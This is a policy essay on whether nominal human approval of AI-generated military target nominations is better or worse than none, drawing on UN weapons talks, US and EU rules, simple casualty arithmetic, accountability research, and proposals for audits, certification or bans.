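The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the commitment that best fits target nominations. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and sets no test of whether the training works.

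The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, goes further. It requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. With some exceptions, it also forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think even this does not deal adequately with the bias.

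Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The earlier wording was "detect, correct or mitigate", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The draft also asks for understandable interfaces, training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do, and limits on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the experts that automation bias threatens meaningful human control.

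The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, the Red Cross had urged governments to keep a requirement in the July draft that the functions of such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped all four words after Russia and the United States insisted on changes, though it still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays the Washington Post, says that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours on revisions on the last day. The deletions included the provision for human review of AI-selected targets. Human Rights Watch does not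 list the clause on automation bias among the cuts, but it may still have been removed.

Dropping predictability and reliability from the text weakens the commitment on automation bias, even if that clause remains, because reviewers can match their trust to a system's performance only if somebody has measured that performance. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To illustrate the danger, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. This restriction would prevent the error caused by the outdated file.

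The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This appears to leave out software that proposes a target and waits for approval. But the lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the text covers any combination of components "operating together" that can perform these tasks. Software that only supplies information to a targeting cycle might therefore count if the cycle includes an autonomous weapon, and could then need the legal review that states carry out for new weapons. Sari doubts that the drafters intended this.

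In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reports. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

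## Whether a nominal human check is worse than none

An army with ten reviewers and 5,000 nominations a day can probably keep only a nominal human check. A reviewer who rejects even one wrong nomination prevents one wrong strike, but some critics think a nominal check does more harm than no check because of how commanders, regulators and the public behave when they know that a person approves each target.

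The comparison is between two versions of a system with the same software and weapons. In one, a person must approve each nomination but catches few errors. In the other, nominations go straight to the weapons, which makes the system an autonomous weapon system. "Worse" can mean that more civilians die, or that the people who die suffer a further wrong because nobody considered their deaths or answers for them. A nominal check could be better than none by one standard and worse by the other.

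The issue came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that does not write laws. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons and warned of an erosion of meaningful human control. Five witnesses from research and advocacy organisations appeared. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance discussed the approval button, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA discussed whether human discernment had occurred, and Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics, discussed auditing.

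### How much extra volume cancels the benefit

Suppose that an army without a check strikes N nominated targets, and that a share *e* of them are wrong. It makes N × *e* wrong strikes. Now add a check with catch rate *c*, and suppose that its presence leads the army to process a share *g* more nominations. Wrong strikes become N × (1 + g) × e × (1 − c). The check does net harm if this is more than N × *e*, which happens when

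g > c ÷ (1 − c).

| Catch rate | Extra volume that cancels the benefit | Volume that does as much harm as 1,000 unchecked nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1,053 |
| 10% | 11% | 1,111 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,250 |
| 40% | 67% | 1,667 |
| 60% | 150% | 2,500 |
| 90% | 900% | 10,000 |

A small increase in strikes can therefore cancel the benefit of a weak check, while a strong one would do net harm only if it led to an enormous increase. The software's accuracy cancels out of the formula only if the extra nominations are as accurate as the rest. If they are wrong twice as often, a check that catches 20% of errors does net harm once strikes increase by more than 12.5%.

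Civilians also die in strikes on real targets, and rejecting wrong nominations does not prevent those deaths. Suppose that 1% of nominations are wrong, that each wrong strike kills four civilians, and that one civilian dies for every ten correct strikes. Without a check, 1,000 nominations lead to 139 civilian deaths, 99 of them in correct strikes. Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors reduce the total to 131, but a 6% increase in nominations would cancel that reduction. If they also refuse 5% of the correct nominations, which spares some bystanders, it would take a 10% increase. This calculation leaves out the military value of the extra strikes, which might shorten a war.

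Removing the nominal check would affect volume most if the army then refused to use the software without a person to approve its output. If 50 of 5,000 nominations are wrong, a check that catches 20% of the errors lets 40 through, while the staff choosing targets by hand in the earlier example approved 8 wrong ones. If removing the check carried more than about a 24% chance that the army would go back to working by hand, keeping it would do more harm on average. With 1,000 nominations and the same error rate, the weak check would let through only 8 errors, the same number as working by hand, so removing it could not reduce errors.

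### Evidence that a check raises volume

Nobody appears to have measured how many more strikes an army carries out because a person approves each one. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* calls the debate about human control "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", which is fair on this point.

Leaders use the human check to reassure the public. In April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Kahn writes in an essay on human-machine teams that a "human-in-the-loop" gives the essay's readers in government "a false sense of security". Neither source shows that anyone ordered an extra strike because of this reassurance.

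Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, comes closer in *The Triage Trap* (2026). He writes that AI recommendations can produce strikes "a commander might otherwise skip". He gives no figures, and he attributes these strikes to the recommendation, which would be there with or without a reviewer.

A human check can also determine whether an army gets the software. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew a red line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. As worded, that line would permit a system with a nominal check. But after Anthropic refused to go further, the Pentagon soon signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". With another supplier available, an army seems less likely to give up the software for lack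 of a check.

The Patriot batteries of 2003 are the closest thing to a real case. After the loss of the British Tornado, commanders added a step before launch and left the batteries in automatic mode. Nobody knows what they would have done without that step, but they might have switched automatic mode off, and then the order to make the launchers ready would not have fired a missile at the F/A-18.

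Lavender is evidence against the idea that a nominal human check is worse than none. By the officers' account, a favourable test sample and pressure for more targets drove its use, and the few seconds of human review seem to have had little influence. In Iran, the supply of aircraft and crews limited the pace of American strikes after the first days, so having a human reviewer probably did not change the daily total much.

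Sam Peltzman raised a similar worry about cars in 1975, arguing that American safety rules had saved no lives because better-protected drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this with seat-belt laws in 2003 and found fewer deaths and no significant sign of riskier driving. This is mildly reassuring, but seat belts prevent close to half of deaths among front-seat occupants in serious crashes, so drivers would have to take far more risks to cancel the benefit. A small increase in risk-taking could cancel the benefit of a human check that catches 10% of errors.

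A nominal check may make governments and suppliers more willing to accept the software in the first place, but it probably doesn't raise the number of strikes from day to day.

### Avoiding the rules for autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected does not need this approval, and software that only nominates targets appears to fall outside the directive. Removing the human reviewer would make the whole chain, from detection to strike, an autonomous weapon system that needs senior approval and realistic testing, but even a reviewer who approves every target keeps the chain out of that category.

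International definitions have the same weakness. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Clicking an approval button is human input, so a treaty with that definition might not cover a system whose reviewers approve every target.

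There is no public evidence that any army keeps reviewers in place to escape these rules. The harm also depends on how strict the rules are, and in the United States they may be getting looser. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. Human Rights Watch says a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. If the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons easily, keeping a nominal check lets it avoid very little scrutiny.

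Regulators could instead close the gap by covering decision support directly, as the House committee's extension of the directive would do. Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the proposal would mean having "some kind of governance" for the systems used in Iran.

Nominal human checks have already been a problem in European data-protection law, which does not cover armies. The law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gave companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. European regulators have advised that a token gesture by that person does not count as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further and ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

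A military equivalent would classify a system by how it works in practice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes a step in this direction by proposing to define AI-powered autonomous weapons by their behaviour. For a nominal check, the reviewers' behaviour matters too. A high approval rate alone proves little, so regulators would need to know how often reviewers catch errors, measured for instance with files planted with known errors.

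### The reviewer as a crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the front end of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

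Elish also discussed the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators had criticised both the driver and the company, which had cut its test crews from two people to one. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so a reviewer who approves a well-presented but outdated file is a clearer example of someone who could not have known better.

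Blaming individuals also explains little when most people would have done the same. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. If most trained pilots make an error, punishing one of them leaves the next pilot with the same checklist.

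Whether armies treat reviewers this way is less clear. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021. It disciplined 16 people, but brought no criminal charges, after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Israel dismissed two officers and reprimanded more senior ones after its strikes on World Central Kitchen aid workers in 2024. As far as the public knows, none of these strikes resulted from a software nomination, but they suggest that sometimes nobody is blamed, not even the person most directly involved.

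This also weakens the argument that a nominal check keeps someone legally answerable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a reviewer who honestly believed what a file said has usually not committed one. The state is responsible for unlawful strikes with or without the check. Kahn points out that armed forces already decide who is responsible when a ship runs aground, and could do the same for autonomous systems. An army could make the commander who deployed a system answerable for all its strikes, without requiring anyone to approve each one.

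A Senate committee has adopted language of this kind in an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, which would require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, an academic quoted in the article, describes the concern as legal and ethical exposure if civilians die "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Elish's worry is that naming such a person can protect the institution without protecting any civilian. Whether the amendment would also protect civilians depends on how senior that person is and whether they control the pace, the threshold and the number of reviewers.

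### What outsiders learn from a strike

Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. His evidence comes from civilian government, where courts and journalists can see more than they can in war.

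*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine things that a person in such a system might be there to do, including correcting errors, bearing responsibility, slowing the process and showing respect for the person affected. When policymakers do not say which they want, they tend to get a person who is badly placed to do any of them. An outsider can then be told truthfully that "a human approved it" without learning what that person was there to do or whether they could do it.

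Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes a letter about Minab in which House Democrats asked whether, if Maven had identified the school as a target, a human had verified "the accuracy of this target". The Pentagon could answer yes even if someone had only clicked to approve it. At the commission hearing, Klasing spoke about whether human discernment had occurred, which is a better question but harder to answer from outside.

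A nominal check can also make it harder to find the cause of a wrong strike. Investigators can attribute the strike to human error without examining the software, or to the software without examining the staffing. Without a reviewer, every wrong strike would plainly be a failure of the system or of the commander who used it.

But reviewers who catch only 20% of wrong nominations still give developers examples they can use to improve the software. More importantly, reviewers can reveal what they saw. The public knows about the 20-second checks on Lavender's nominations because officers who carried them out talked to journalists. An army that sent nominations straight to its weapons would still employ engineers and commanders who could speak out, but fewer people would have seen individual cases.

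### What a weak check still stops

Reviewers who miss most ordinary errors may still notice a gross one. If a database fault made the software nominate every building on a street, or an allied headquarters, even a tired reviewer would probably refuse to approve the strikes. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. He did not need the raw data to find the warning implausible. The catch rate for ordinary errors therefore understates the value of a human reviewer, perhaps by a lot if rare faults would cause hundreds of wrong strikes.

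Defenders also say that a person slows the killing, but this is truer of a real check than a nominal one. Ten reviewers spending 20 seconds on each nominated target could get through 21,600 in a 12-hour shift, far more than any army is known to have struck in a day.

A weak check may also be easier to strengthen than an absent one, since staff, screens and the habit of asking for approval already exist. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force tightened control during the same war. More often, armed forces have reduced their checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, warns that standards of protection gradually fall as people get used to reduced judgment.

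### Responsibility and dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a person should deliberate before another person is killed, and that leaving the decision to a machine may violate the dignity of the person killed.

By that standard a nominal check achieves almost nothing. An officer who listens for a man's voice has not considered whether this particular man should die. The check may even be worse than none, since the army claims to have shown a respect it did not show. A sceptic would answer that war has never offered much individual consideration. Gunners who shell a column of tanks know nothing about the crews, and few people think this alone wrongs the crews. The objection to nominal checks is strongest for lists of named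 people, where the attack rests on a judgment about one individual.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a machine interferes with a person's own agency and with the duty to exercise judgment. B. could describe himself as a stamp of approval because he knew his signature implied more scrutiny than he had given. Yet a reviewer can also refuse on grounds of conscience or law, and removing the reviewer removes that chance to refuse. Its value depends on whether anyone does refuse, and the testimony from Gaza contains little sign of it.

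People who agree that nominal checks are mostly ineffective disagree about what should replace them.

### Certifying the machine and dropping the check

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 that armies should focus on "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People are slow and make mistakes under pressure, so armies should have to prove through rigorous testing that an autonomous weapon does better than people in the same circumstances. If it does, requiring a person to approve its decisions makes little sense.

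This works best where conditions are stable and failures are visible, as with the flight computer on an aircraft carrier. Talbert also accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed. Cummings was writing about weapons, however, and a judgment that a building stores rockets is harder to certify than a weapon.

A one-off certificate is a poor fit for learned software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges a serious case for autonomy but notes that the behaviour of trained systems outside their training conditions "is not reliably predictable". It contrasts the constrained conditions of air defence with those of cities and ground combat. Enemies also adapt. Talbert describes a training exercise in which a role-player defeated an AI tracker with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and cites reports of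 Chinese exercises in which decoys drew fire away from real weapons. A certificate would have to lapse whenever the terrain, the software version or the enemy's tactics changed. It would also have to cover the database, since a perfect detector would not have corrected the old entry for the school in Minab.

Dropping the check would free its staff to do audits. Ten reviewers could complete 120 hour-long audits a day, which would soon give a commander a good estimate of the error rate. Oliverio reports that Chapa emphasized auditing at the commission hearing, which is compatible with this approach, though audits do not require dropping the check. With 5,000 nominations a day, 50 of them wrong, the nominal check stops about ten errors, while auditors who examined 120 random files before the strikes would find about one. Replacing the check with audits would therefore reduce errors overall only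 if the findings cut the number of wrong nominations by a further 18% or so, through better software or lower volume. That is achievable if commanders act on the audits, but if they do not, more errors will get through than before.

### Restoring a real check at lower volume

Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each nomination can handle 240 a day. If 1% of nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, about one wrong nomination gets through each day. With 5,000 nominations a day and a 20% catch rate, 40 would get through. Most of the improvement comes from the lower volume, because a 20% catch rate at 240 nominations would let through only about two.

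Slower review would leave some real targets alone, and some of those would go on to kill people. In the Iran war, this harm may have been smaller than it sounds. At the third week's pace of strikes, spending half an hour on every target would have taken at most 21 reviewers. Mobile launchers need a faster process, and Talbert would reserve deliberately slow review for strikes where escalation and legality matter most. He observes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve. He wants the software to hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment.

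Legislators tend to write laws that a nominal check could satisfy. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would subject intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). One person clicking "accept" would meet that requirement. The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, which is a stronger check because a reviewer could not confirm one program's output with another's. It would not necessarily have saved the school, because people had recorded the outdated classification and a human record counts as a non-AI source. The requirement would need to specify how recent the source must be.

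The US government also resists firm numbers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American representatives rejected fixed thresholds at the March 2026 expert talks in Geneva, where several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American concern that one rule cannot suit both a depot and an incoming missile is reasonable, but it is a reason to set different thresholds rather than none. Without a minimum catch rate or a regular test, a restored check could decay again unnoticed as the software improved.

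### Prohibiting such targeting

Amnesty International and other groups want to go further than a treaty limited to autonomous weapons. Their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. This would cover decision support, so a nominal human check would not exempt a system.

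A ban would end the wrong strikes that come from software nominations, but staff choosing targets by hand would still make errors on a smaller number of targets. In the earlier examples, they approved as many wrong buildings as reviewers using good software. The case for a ban is therefore stronger if an army uses the software to expand its target list, as the officers said Israel did, than if it would have attacked the same places without it.

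Enforcement looks very difficult. The same software can find trucks for a targeting cell or a disaster-relief team. Dropping one supplier did not stop the Pentagon, and the UN talks require consensus among states that include the keenest users. Some forces already seem to do without the human check. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* relays reports that Russia has used drones in Ukraine that strike without a human making the final decision, and says that one hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Piloted drones also hit petrol stations, so the case does not show whether a human reviewer would have prevented the strike.

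A narrower ban has better prospects. The draft treaty text combines prohibitions with regulations, an approach that Human Rights Watch welcomes in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). States could treat target nominations the same way. They could prohibit those that no reviewer can verify, such as the nomination of a person because of a score computed from phone records, and regulate those based on a clear and recent image. The objections from dignity are strongest for such scores, and the human check is weakest. Even this ban would be hard to apply. In the dispute over Lavender, for example, the Israeli army maintains that the system is only a database.
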